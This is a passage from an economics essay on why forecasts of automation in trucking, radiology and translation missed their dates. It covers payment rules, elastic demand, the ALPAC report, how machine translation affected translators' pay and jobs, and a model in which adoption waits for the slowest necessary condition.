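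Payment rules are another obstacle, because Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people on low incomes) pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. The cost of the physician's time therefore stays in *m*, the cost of running the machine in the break-even formula, just as the observer's wage does for a self-driving truck. The software can still save money by making the physician faster, but it cannot save the whole wage.

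### The rest of the working day

In 2012 researchers followed radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered. The 36 percent figure appears in most accounts of why Hinton was wrong, but it is old and comes from hospital staff. The Royal College's 2025 figure for Britain is 48 percent, including time spent reading alongside trainees. Meetings with other specialists about individual patients take another 16 percent.

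The share matters because it limits what faster reading can save. If a radiologist spends a share *s* of the day reading, and AI makes reading *k* times as fast, the same radiologist can handle

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as many scans, assuming that the other tasks grow in step with the scans. The table shows how much the number of scans would have to grow to keep every radiologist fully employed. The share for a remote reader is invented.

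| Share of time spent reading | Growth needed if reading time halves | Growth needed if reading takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (three hospitals, 2012) | 22% | 56% |
| 48% (Britain, 2025) | 32% | 92% |
| 90% (remote reader) | 82% | 900% |

Remote readers work for companies that interpret scans for many hospitals, and they rarely see a patient. Someone commenting on Mousa's essay made the good objection that the 2012 study leaves them out. In Britain about 650 senior radiologists, a tenth of those licensed, now do most of their work for such companies, more than twice as many as five years earlier. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* found that only 12.8 percent of job listings from American hospital systems offered remote work, so the job that Gans and Mousa describe is still the usual one in hospitals.

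Hinton was thinking of a remote reader, or someone very like one. In the 2026 interview he explained that a former student had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans, and "he was my model for radiologist". That job was nearly identical to the task of interpreting scans, so premise 4 would have been close to true for it.

### Film, digital images and elastic demand

Radiologists who read scans faster may read more of them. Economists call demand *elastic* when it grows by a larger percentage than the price or waiting time falls. If demand for scans is elastic, faster reading increases radiologists' total work.

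The usual evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' output rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. At hospitals that made the change, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for patients admitted. Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, without a matching rise in doctor visits. Doctors had started to order scans they would not have ordered before, such as whole-body CT scans after an accident.

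The episode shows that demand can absorb a large gain in productivity, but it does not quite show that demand was elastic. If waiting times halved and the number of scans rose by 60 percent, demand grew less than proportionally. The effect on radiologists' jobs depends on how fast scans grew relative to productivity. A 60 percent rise in scans would have more than absorbed the 27 percent productivity gain for X-rays but not the 98 percent gain for CT, though CT scans may have grown faster than the average. Scanners were also getting faster at the time, which would have increased demand even if hospitals had kept using film.

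Faster reading does little to make a scan cheaper, because the patient or insurer also pays for the machine, the building and the technologist. Suppose that interpretation makes up a quarter of the cost and AI allows radiologists to read 50 percent more scans an hour. The cost of a scan then falls by about 8 percent, but the number of scans must rise by 50 percent to keep all the radiologists busy. Few products sell that much more after so small a price cut. If faster reading increases demand enough to protect radiologists' jobs, it must do so mainly through shorter waits and new uses for scans.

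### Demand against law and payment

Hinton now gives elastic demand as the first reason the 2016 prediction failed. He says AI makes radiologists more efficient, which leads to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. Another reader of Mousa's essay thought that rules on approval and payment mattered much more, and concluded that the outcome would be different in professions without that protection, such as software development.

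Demand has grown: American radiologists' caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and the number of complex scans in England rose 9 percent in one year. But elastic demand is a response to cheaper or quicker scans, and in Britain AI has hardly changed how long radiologists take. The Royal College attributes the growth mainly to an aging population, new screening programs, guidelines that call for more imaging, and doctors' reluctance to take risks. These would have increased demand even without AI. English emergency departments sent twice as many patients for CT in 2023–24 as in 2016–17, though about the same share of the population visited them.

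AI may be creating demand for radiologists in one area, scanning. Some tools speed up the scanner, which then produces more images that a radiologist still has to read. More British departments say these tools have increased their workload than say they have reduced it.

Rules on approval and payment explain why a doctor signs every report, but not why the doctor isn't much faster, since no law prevents a radiologist from using an assistive tool to finish sooner. The tools' narrowness and false alarms better explain the lack of speed. Medicare's payment rules also do not apply in Britain, where the health service spent £362 million in 2025 on outside readers, overtime and temporary staff, so it had a strong reason to save radiologists' time. AI use there spread to three-quarters of radiology departments, but the reported shortfall still grew.

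The rules are partly a response to the technology's weaknesses, which makes the two views hard to separate. Gans points out that insurers' fear of one error repeated across many patients reflects a real risk. If the United States had dropped its rules in 2020, hospitals would have had hundreds of programs that each answered one question, and would still have needed someone to look at the rest of the image. On this evidence, weak tools and the rules together kept radiologists in their jobs, while growing demand and a limited supply of doctors raised their pay. Elastic demand has had little effect so far because reading has not become much faster, but it would begin to matter if reading sped up.

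### The challenge in 2026

That may be starting to happen. Newer systems called vision-language models can examine a whole image and draft a report, so they are not limited to one finding. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reported in September on new radiology practices built around AI, which claim to make radiologists more efficient. In Britain, report drafting is the use of AI most likely to cut the workload. Only 11 percent of departments have tried it, but about a quarter of those that use it say it does, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

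The best evidence that AI can take over part of the reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read roughly the riskiest tenth and one radiologist read the rest. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms.

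Screening can also find harmless cancers, so the researchers waited to see how many women developed cancer between screening rounds, often because the last screening had missed it. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* mentions the results, which came out in 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI method was no worse, and it did.

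This result, which comes from ordinary screening, is much better than any from computer-aided mammography, but it carries over poorly to the United States. Nearly all of the 44 percent came from dropping the second radiologist, and American radiologists usually read mammograms alone. Only a program that removed that sole reader would save a comparable amount of work there. American specialists have been cautious about the tools they already have. In a survey of 215 breast radiologists, about 47 percent used AI to detect cancer. The researchers concluded that the tools needed more refinement to make a meaningful difference, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

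Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth writes that hospital leaders who want to do this cite lower costs and AI's results in screening mammography, and blame regulation for the delay. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so benefits if hospitals keep employing them. Seth replies that radiologists' pay is less than 1 percent of a hospital's operating costs, and that without a radiologist it is unclear who is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

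Katz's claim is more credible now than it would have been in 2016, and it may be right for some screening mammograms. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so its results support using one radiologist instead of two and do not yet show what happens without any. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he did not know whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer.

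## Machine translation and falling pay for translators

Premise 5 is that automation soon reduces the number of workers. Radiology can't be used to test this, because software has not yet taken over much of a radiologist's work. Machine translation did arrive, about sixty years after the first dated forecast, and translators' pay began to fall well before their number did.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

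On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. In the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported that the project's scientists expected to make translation quick, accurate and easy within a few years. Leon Dostert, who had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and led Georgetown University's half of the project, thought machines might be translating in "important functional areas of several languages" in "five, perhaps three, years".

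Dostert told Plumb that his team had chosen Russian because it was difficult. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, attributes the choice to the Cold War, when Americans worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities. Over the next decade, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. Demand for Russian texts therefore explains the funding. But Dostert based the date in his forecast on the demonstration, so he was forecasting from the technology's capability rather than from demand.

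The program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules. One rule reversed word order. The Russian for "major general" puts the word for "general" first, so the programmers attached a numbered tag to each of the two words. When the computer reached the second tag, it checked for the first and, if it was there, printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule used endings to choose between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the computer printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

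The team had written the rules and dictionary for sentences it had chosen itself. Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, but a bigger dictionary also adds more meanings. If ten words in a sentence have two possible meanings each, the sentence has 1,024 possible readings, and word endings rule out few of them.

In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. Dostert's five-year forecast had expired in 1959, and Mullins's margin of 30 percent would extend the deadline only to the middle of 1960.

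### What the ALPAC committee found

In October 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them on the research. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Much of its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is a study of the labor market for translators, though people remember it for its verdict on machine translation.

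The committee found a surplus of translators. The public employment office in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year, while the typical government scientist earned $9,000, yet few translators left.

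Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC asked them why, and 25 replied. Nine of those clearly confirmed the problem, but seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorized positions and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. The seven offices wanted more translations but had no budget to hire, like the British hospitals that report too few radiologists during a hiring freeze. Requests for one free translation program ran at five times its capacity, but ALPAC dismissed this as evidence of a shortage, reasoning that people will ask for almost unlimited amounts of anything free.

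Human translators were cheap as well as plentiful. The government's service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's human-corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. A Russian text grows longer in English, but not by enough to close that gap. The Air Force system also took 109 days to deliver an average document. Physics readers given its corrected output scored 13 percent lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation, and those given its raw output scored 29 percent lower. But ALPAC thought that many agencies were getting human translations that were not good enough for their purpose, and that price was an unreliable guide to quality.

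The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It recommended funding linguistics and tools to help human translators, such as the computer-made glossaries that the West German armed forces were testing. Translators who had to look up technical terms by hand took 66 percent more time on average than those who had a glossary.

ALPAC added that it might have thought differently if there had been a pressing need for machine translation. This reversed the market-driver argument by treating the lack of a translator shortage as a reason not to automate. It was sound advice on spending, since the government had put some $20 million into the research, more than it paid for a whole year of translation, to mechanize an industry of fewer than 5,000 people. But the surplus of Russian translators in 1966 was no guide to when machine translation would work. Victor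 Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that automatic translation would one day be feasible but that nobody could say when, a view that has held up better than any dated forecast of the period.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's verdict ended large-scale American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public that the technology was hopeless. He notes, however, that Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963, that a few projects carried on into the 1970s, and that the true sum spent was probably nearer $12 or $13 million. He also faults the committee for considering only the government's need for Russian translation, when the larger demand would come from international business.

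### From rules to language models

ALPAC printed four machine translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants sent into orbit, because the Russian word *luk* means both. Another translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics." Later methods differ mainly in how they choose between possible meanings.

A *rule-based* system has a dictionary and a grammar that people wrote by hand. To translate *luk* correctly, somebody has to write a rule that picks "onion" in a list of vegetables, and then write similar rules for thousands of other words.

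A *statistical* system, the type that researchers developed from about 1990, learns from millions of sentences that people have already translated. Given a Russian sentence *r*, it searches for the English sentence *e* that gives the largest value of

P(*e*) × P(*r* | *e*)

The first term is how likely the English sentence is, which the system estimates from large amounts of English text. The second is how likely a translator would be to produce the Russian from that English. "Wheat, peas, onion" is far more common in English than "wheat, peas, bow", so the system chooses the vegetable without anyone writing a rule. Google Translate used this method when it opened in 2006. The method assembled sentences from phrases a few words long, so it often missed how the beginning of a sentence affected the end.

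A *neural* system uses one large network to read the whole sentence, turn it into numbers and write the translation a word at a time, basing each word on the entire original and the words already written. Researchers had good results with this method by 2014. Google switched to it in 2016 and 2017, which explains the jump in quality that translators noticed around then. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that relates each word directly to every other word.

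Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT are also transformers. They learn from far more text than exists in translated pairs, and they can take in a whole document along with instructions about style and vocabulary. Their translations read naturally, and Antoni Oliver, who studies machine translation at the Open University of Catalonia, said in Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* (2026) that errors are now less perceptible. A wrong legal term in a fluent sentence is harder to notice than a phrase like "Cages of different fabrics".

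### Google Translate and American translators

Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. In a 2025 study of 695 local labor markets in the United States, the Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that translators did worse in the job market in areas where more people used Google Translate.

A simple comparison of this kind could mislead in either direction. A city with many immigrants and exporters will use the app more and also hire more translators, which would hide any harm. A city whose translation firms were already closing might turn to the app as a substitute, which would exaggerate the harm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with old birth rates. In this case, the variable must make people in some areas more likely to use the app but have no other connection with translators' jobs. The result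 pointed in the same direction as the simple comparison. Placebo tests, which check that no effect appears where the app should have had none, also supported this finding.

Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Official counts, which include interpreters, rose from 58,400 to 78,300 over those years, a gain of 19,900. If the two sets of figures are comparable, employment would have grown by about 48,000 without machine translation, which therefore removed more than half of the growth. Employment still rose by a third, so the official counts alone would not have revealed this loss.

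The effect also reached workers other than translators. In areas with heavy use of Google Translate, fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The drop was smaller in computing and engineering, perhaps because technical work needs more precise communication.

Machine translation affected freelance websites sooner than the wider labor market. Google introduced its neural system for different languages at different times, which let Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal compare languages before and after the change in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*. Purchases of routine human translation fell by 13 to 20 percent, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). *AI and Jobs* (2023) found, in a sample of 2,276 workers, that translators on one platform took on 9 percent fewer jobs than matched freelancers in construction design after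 ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Clients on these sites mostly buy short, cheap jobs, so the figures overstate the effect on the whole profession, but they are an early sign of where it was heading.

### Post-editing and the price of a word

Clients who needed a document translated used to choose between paying a translator and doing without. They can now also use raw machine output, which costs almost nothing, or pay for *post-editing*, in which a person corrects the machine's draft. In 2023 the analyst Arle Lommel said in Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that a post-edited translation typically cost about 60 percent as much as a human one. Many clients will accept slightly worse text for that discount, so machine translation lowers prices long before it can match a translator, much as the tomato harvester limited what growers would pay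 pickers.

Much of the cut has come out of translators' pay. One agency cut the rate it paid Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programs in Czech, from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the newspaper that agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

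Suppose a translator handles 2,500 words a day at 12 cents a word and earns $300. The agency switches to post-editing and halves the rate to 6 cents. If correcting is quicker than translating and output rises by half, to 3,750 words, the translator earns $225, which is a quarter less for the same working day. In general, if the rate falls by a share *c*, output has to rise by

*c* / (1 − *c*)

to keep income the same.

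| Cut in the rate | Extra output needed to earn the same |
|---|---|
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% (the Czech subtitler) | 233% |

The effect on the number of translators depends on how much more translation clients buy. In the example, each translator gets through 50% more words. If clients also buy 50% more words at the lower price, as many translators have full-time work as before, but each earns a quarter less. If clients buy no more, a third of the translators have no work. Demand can therefore be elastic enough to protect jobs but not pay, and counting translators would not reveal the fall in earnings.

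Even when work declines, the loss appears first in hours. Many translators are freelancers, and agencies can cut costs by sending them fewer assignments instead of dismissing them. Someone who loses half their work this way still counts as one translator.

ALPAC saw early signs of this in 1965, when it asked 23 translators to translate one passage of a Russian book and post-edit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators would have produced 34 percent less by switching to post-editing, and the four slowest would have produced 37 percent more. Eleven of the 20 who answered said without reservation that they would post-edit regularly for less than their normal rate, and six of those would have accepted half or less. Only one of the eleven post-edited fast enough to make up for the lower rate. The committee was surprised that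 people would do the same work for less money, although it had itself described a market with far more translators than jobs.

Machine drafts are much better now, and Lommel argues that they let translators work through more words an hour. Many translators disagree. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that proper checking is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because it means reading two texts at once and doubting both. These translators have a grievance, and a less careful editor can go faster. But the pay rate depends on how much time agencies assume the machine saves, so a translator who checks thoroughly is not paid for the extra time.

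*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes agencies imposing post-editing on translators, often through online platforms that also assign and grade the work. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse such jobs and that less skilled people take them instead. The newspaper also found that more companies now skip the human check. Post-editing may therefore be a step toward fewer jobs.

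### Jobs and pay up to 2026

The table shows US figures for interpreters and translators together. The latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The job counts for 2016 and 2023 are earlier Bureau figures reported by Slator, a news site for the translation business. The pay figures exclude the self-employed.

| Year | Jobs | Median pay | Lead over the median American worker |
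|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | 25% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 | 19% |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | 18% |

Employment fell by 4,400, or about 6 percent, between 2023 and 2025. Self-employed workers accounted for practically the whole decline. Their share of the total fell from 32 percent in 2023, as Slator reported, to 28 percent in 2025, or from about 25,100 people to about 20,700.

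Employed translators' pay has also fallen only modestly. Understanding AI calculated that their median pay fell 8 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2021, and it has roughly kept up with prices since. The Financial Times found that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. Their median pay is still above the national median, which is lower than the average because a minority of very high salaries pulls the average up. The steepest cuts are in freelance rates, which the official pay figures don't cover.

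The same newspaper calculated that translators' share of all American jobs is down almost 20 percent from its peak. It also reported that new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT launched.

Surveys suggest more translators will leave. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it and 17.8 percent were undecided. Many reported losing work, and most of those with a view said their work had moved from translating toward post-editing. Only 18 percent of members began the survey, and those with the strongest feelings may have been the most likely to answer. But translators whom AI had already driven out of the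 profession were probably no longer on the mailing list.

The same survey gives a reason to expect the number of translators to fall further as older ones retire. Almost half of the respondents had worked for more than 20 years, and only 2 percent for two years or less. Of the 48 who could supervise a student, nearly half had become less willing to or would no longer do so.

### Reading too much into steady employment

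In June 2024, an NPR article published by Michigan Public, *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?*, concluded that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". It supported this with census data showing 11 percent more interpreters and translators in 2023 than in 2020, and noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 4 percent growth over the next decade. Instead, the bureau's own count fell by 6 percent in two years.

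Two years of data cannot prove that AI caused the fall, and the bureau, which changed its methods after 2018, still expects 2 percent growth by 2035. But the article's headline figure was a poor guide to the market, where the number of freelance projects had already been falling for more than a year and rates for longer. Acemoglu made a better prediction in the same article, that most translators' incomes would probably suffer as machines made translation more plentiful, though he also told NPR that AI was not reliable enough to work without people.

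Official forecasters made the same mistake earlier. In 2017 the bureau projected 80,300 jobs by 2026, and the 2025 count was 6,400 lower. The bureau expected more trade and immigration to increase demand for translation, and they did. Understanding AI cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from language services grew 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022. But machines did an increasing share of the work.

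### Translation that still needs people

Translators have kept the most work where mistakes have serious consequences, where the meaning isn't clear from the text alone, or where the law requires a human translator.

Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents in Spain, told Understanding AI in 2023 that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for confidence in someone. There are 20 or 30 ways to translate the legal concept, and the right one depends on both countries' law and on the document. Some of Leon's translations go to courts and government offices that accept them only with an expert's signature. In the United States, civil rights law requires courts and schools to provide language services, but it does not by itself mandate a human translator for every page.

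Short texts can be harder to translate than long ones. Video game companies often need translations of single words, such as the name of a weapon, and a translator may have to play the game to find out what the word refers to. The language-learning company Duolingo told NPR that people translated all the buttons in its app, because a mistake there would be too damaging and because machines could not match its playful tone.

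Some of these protections will last longer than others. When a machine lacks context, that is partly because the client did not provide it, and newer models can read an entire contract or game script before they start translating. Better software does not reduce courts' demand for a signature or clients' wish to have somebody to blame. Interpreters are further protected because much of their work takes place face to face in hospitals and courtrooms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the spread of video calls to increase the need for sign language interpreters.

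Jean-François Cuennet, who translates from German into French for Swiss public agencies, charities and companies, told Ara Balears that he now gets only difficult texts, because machines do the easy ones, and that he gets fewer texts overall. The Quebec translators most often responded by specializing or training further. As more of them move into law and medicine, they will compete with the translators already working in those fields, and rates could fall even for texts that no machine can yet translate safely.

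## Which causes the forecasters misjudged

Of the three occupations, translators were the least scarce, yet machines have taken over the largest part of their work. Radiologists were probably the scarcest, and software has barely cut their hours. Automation did not arrive in order of scarcity, so the forecasters must have misjudged something else as well.

The table compares what forecasters expected with what happened. Most of the trucking forecasts come from Otto, Santens and the American Trucking Associations, and most of the radiology forecasts come from Hinton and from Mikuckis and colleagues. Most of the translation forecasts come from Dostert and the agencies that funded the research in the 1950s.

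| Cause | Trucking | Radiology | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Expected: 175,000 drivers short by 2024. Outcome: the shortage eased in a freight slump, then returned in 2026. | Expected: health care 731,000 workers short by 2025. Outcome: radiologists were scarce and their pay rose. | Expected: too few translators for Soviet publications. Outcome: ALPAC found more translators than jobs. |
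| Cost | Expected: a $30,000 kit would soon pay for itself. Outcome: about $8.60 a mile in 2026, against $2.26 with a driver. | Expected: AI would do the work of 2,500 radiologists by 2025. Outcome: perhaps half that, on generous assumptions. | Expected: quick and easy translation. Outcome: dearer than human work in the 1960s, almost free by the 2010s. |
| Reliability | Expected: ready in 2015. Outcome: first driverless highway freight service in 2025. | Expected: better than radiologists within five to ten years. Outcome: true of single findings, often at one hospital. | Expected: three to five years from 1954. Outcome: about sixty years. |
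| Permission and liability | Expected: the law was the last barrier. Outcome: Texas removed it in 2017, and service took eight more years. | Expected: forecasters said little about it. Outcome: insurers and payment rules still require a doctor. | Expected: forecasters said little about it. Outcome: few barriers outside courts and official documents. |
| Remaining tasks | Expected: highway driving was most of the job. Outcome: inspections, fuel stops and local streets needed separate solutions. | Expected: reading scans was the job. Outcome: it takes 36 to 48 percent of a hospital radiologist's time. | Expected: machines would need little help. Outcome: correcting their drafts became a job, at lower pay. |
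| Demand response | Expected: freight would keep growing. Outcome: it slumped after 2022. | Expected: there were already plenty of radiologists. Outcome: caseloads rose 25 percent from 2018 to early 2025. | Expected: 80,300 American jobs by 2026. Outcome: demand grew, but machines did more of the work, and there were 73,900 jobs in 2025. |

The forecasters made their largest errors by misjudging reliability. Santens was about ten years early and Dostert more than fifty. Both had watched a machine do the core task under conditions that its makers chose. Hinton's error was smaller, because software matched radiologists on some findings within a year or two, but a hospital could not rely on it to read a whole image.

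Errors about scarcity mattered less. Mikuckis and colleagues correctly predicted that radiologists would be scarce but overestimated what AI would do about it. A forecaster in 2015 who predicted the driver shortage perfectly would have expected it to peak in 2021, four years before Aurora's first driverless trips.

Forecasters gave the need for permission either too much weight or too little. Santens overstated the importance of the law, while Hinton's advice about training radiologists didn't account for the insurers and payment rules that keep a doctor involved. The tasks that automation would leave to people were easier to foresee, since forecasters could have asked truckers and radiologists how they spent the day. Those tasks may also last. D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) interviewed experts for *Autonomous Trucking* about driverless trucks, driver-assistance systems and platoons, in which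 trucks follow one another closely under linked controls. They concluded that people will keep working alongside the machines in all three.

### The limiting condition

A simple model explains why good information about scarcity helped so little. Suppose a firm needs four things before it can adopt a machine. The machine must cost less than the workers, it must be reliable, regulators and insurers must accept it, and the firm must have integrated it, meaning that it has adapted the rest of its business. Adoption then happens on the latest of the four dates:

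*T* = max(*T*cost, *T*reliability, *T*permission, *T*integration)

Automation happens only when the last of its necessary conditions is met. A labor shortage raises wages, so it directly affects only when automation becomes cheaper than workers.

If a hypothetical machine becomes cheaper than workers in 2020, reliable in 2025 and legal in 2026, and firms finish integrating it in 2028, adoption comes in 2028. A severe labor shortage could raise wages enough to make the machine cheaper than workers in 2017, but adoption would still come in 2028 because firms would not finish integrating it until then. The adoption date would also stay the same if the shortage ended and the machine did not become cheaper than workers until 2027.

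Scarcity matters when cost is the limiting condition, and even then only up to a point. Let *M* be the latest of the other three dates, and let a shortage bring the cost date forward by *s* years. If the cost date is no later than *M*, the shortage brings adoption forward by nothing. Otherwise it brings adoption forward by whichever is smaller:

*s* or *T*cost − *M*

If automation would become cost-effective in 2030 and the other conditions for adoption will be met by 2028, a labor shortage that makes it cost-effective three years sooner speeds up adoption by only two years, because adoption must still wait until 2028 for integration.

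This explains the case of California's tomato growers, who already had a working harvester on the market when the Bracero program ended. It also applies to trucking, where the main obstacle has probably changed. Reliability held back the first driverless service, since Texas had allowed the trucks for years and Aurora's investors were willing to cover its losses. Wider adoption is probably now limited by cost, which Goldman Sachs expects to fall below that of a human-driven truck in 2028. A driver shortage could therefore do more to speed up driverless trucking in 2027 than it did in 2021.

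The model also shows why forecasters who judge each condition separately tend to predict adoption too early. If four independent conditions each have a 50 percent chance of being met by a given year, the chance that all four are met is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. For an even chance of adoption by that year, each condition needs a probability of about 84 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose each condition is equally likely to be met at any time between the start of 2020 and the start of 2030. Each then has a 50% chance of being met by the start of 2025, so a forecaster might reasonably predict adoption in 2025. But the chance that all four have been met doesn't reach 50% until about the middle of 2028. The forecast would be more than three years too early even though the forecaster had judged every condition correctly.

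### When scarcity moves more than the cost

The main objection to this model is that its conditions are not independent. A labor shortage makes a machine more valuable, which attracts research funding and so improves reliability. It also gives firms a reason to lobby for permission and reorganize their work early. If a shortage causes all four conditions to be met sooner, much of the market-driver argument still holds.

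The forecasters were partly right about labor shortages. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of aging countries found that a scarcity of workers led firms to develop machines as well as buy them. Labor shortages also affect lawmakers. D'Agostino's *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety* lists them among the pressures on California as it considered whether to lift its ban on heavy self-driving vehicles.

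All four conditions are also more likely to be in place if they are linked. Suppose there is an even chance that a shortage brings in a lot of money and attention, and that each condition's chance of being in place by the given year is 80 percent if it does and 20 percent otherwise. Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all four are in place rises from 6 percent to about 21 percent. It would reach 50 percent only if the conditions always arrived together.

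How much a shortage speeds up adoption depends on how much it speeds up the slowest condition. In the invented example, suppose a shortage brings reliability and permission forward by two years each but integration by only six months. Adoption then moves from 2028 to the middle of 2027. Money speeds up some conditions much more than others. It can quickly pay for sensors and lawyers, but AT&T, a rich company with a pressing need for operators, still took decades to redesign its telephones, directories and procedures around the switch.

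The historical links were also too weak to support the objection. American funding for machine translation of Russian had not produced a useful system by 1966, and Japan's subsidies for care robots did not make lifting aids worth keeping. California kept its ban on heavy self-driving trucks in 2021, even though the estimated driver shortage reached a record high that year.

A labor shortage can also make automation harder. A short-staffed firm may have nobody free to test a new system and retrain people to use it. The shortage may also end before the research it prompted is finished.

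The objection is therefore right that labor shortages make automation more likely and somewhat earlier, but it does less to support the predicted dates. To predict the year, a forecaster also needs to know which condition for automation will take longest to meet and how quickly money can change it, and can't infer either from the size of the shortage.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

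A forecast about automation can change the labor market it describes, because workers hear it. This can make the forecast self-fulfilling, if it causes the event it predicts, or self-defeating, if it helps prevent that event.

The American Trucking Associations' shortage projections may have been mildly self-defeating. Costello and Suarez meant theirs as a warning, and carriers that believe a warning have a reason to raise pay. Forecasts of driverless trucks could work the other way. If they deter people from becoming drivers, drivers become scarce, pay rises, and fleets have a stronger reason to buy the trucks. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, describes this loop and offers a simple account of how it begins. A newcomer compares a threatened job that pays *w*₁ with a safe one that pays *w*₂. If the newcomer discounts future income at a rate *r* and believes that the threatened job has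 a chance *δ* of disappearing each year, it is worth taking only if

*w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ (1 + *δ*/*r*)

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a 1 percent yearly chance of obsolescence, a threatened job must pay 20 percent more than a safe one to be equally attractive. This figure is too high, because the formula assumes an endless career and no income after the job disappears. But it shows why fear of obsolescence should deter young workers most, since a 60-year-old driver who plans to retire at 65 needs hardly any premium.

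To test whether drivers behave this way, Salman studied the effect of Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry no freight but are a visible sign of progress in self-driving. In California, the share of licenses that were for tractor-trailers fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in zip codes where Waymo operated, compared with other zip codes in the same county. Waymo might have chosen areas that drivers were already leaving, so Salman also looked at New York State, where it offered no service. New Yorkers with more Facebook connections to San Francisco and Phoenix had presumably heard more about the taxis. A one-standard-deviation increase in these connections reduced the tractor-trailer share of new licenses by 0.23 percentage points, or about 9 percent. Among younger people the share fell by 0.41 points. Connections to cities without driverless taxis had no clear effect.

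Applied to the whole country, the New York estimate implies about 180,000 fewer drivers, close to the shortage that Costello and Suarez projected for 2024. The match is a coincidence, and the national figure is rough because it extrapolates from licenses in one state to jobs in all fifty. Drivers in exposed areas also worked longer hours, which would have made up for some of the missing drivers.

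In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern among teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, just before motor trucks replaced them. They call this stage "anticipatory dread". Between 1910 and 1920, men who were 30 at the end of the decade became teamsters at about two-thirds the rate of the decade before, while the rate rose among the oldest workers. By 1919, teamsters' pay had risen about 8 percent relative to other trades, and it fell about 20 percent the following year. The First World War may explain part of the rise in pay, but it explains the shift toward older recruits less well.

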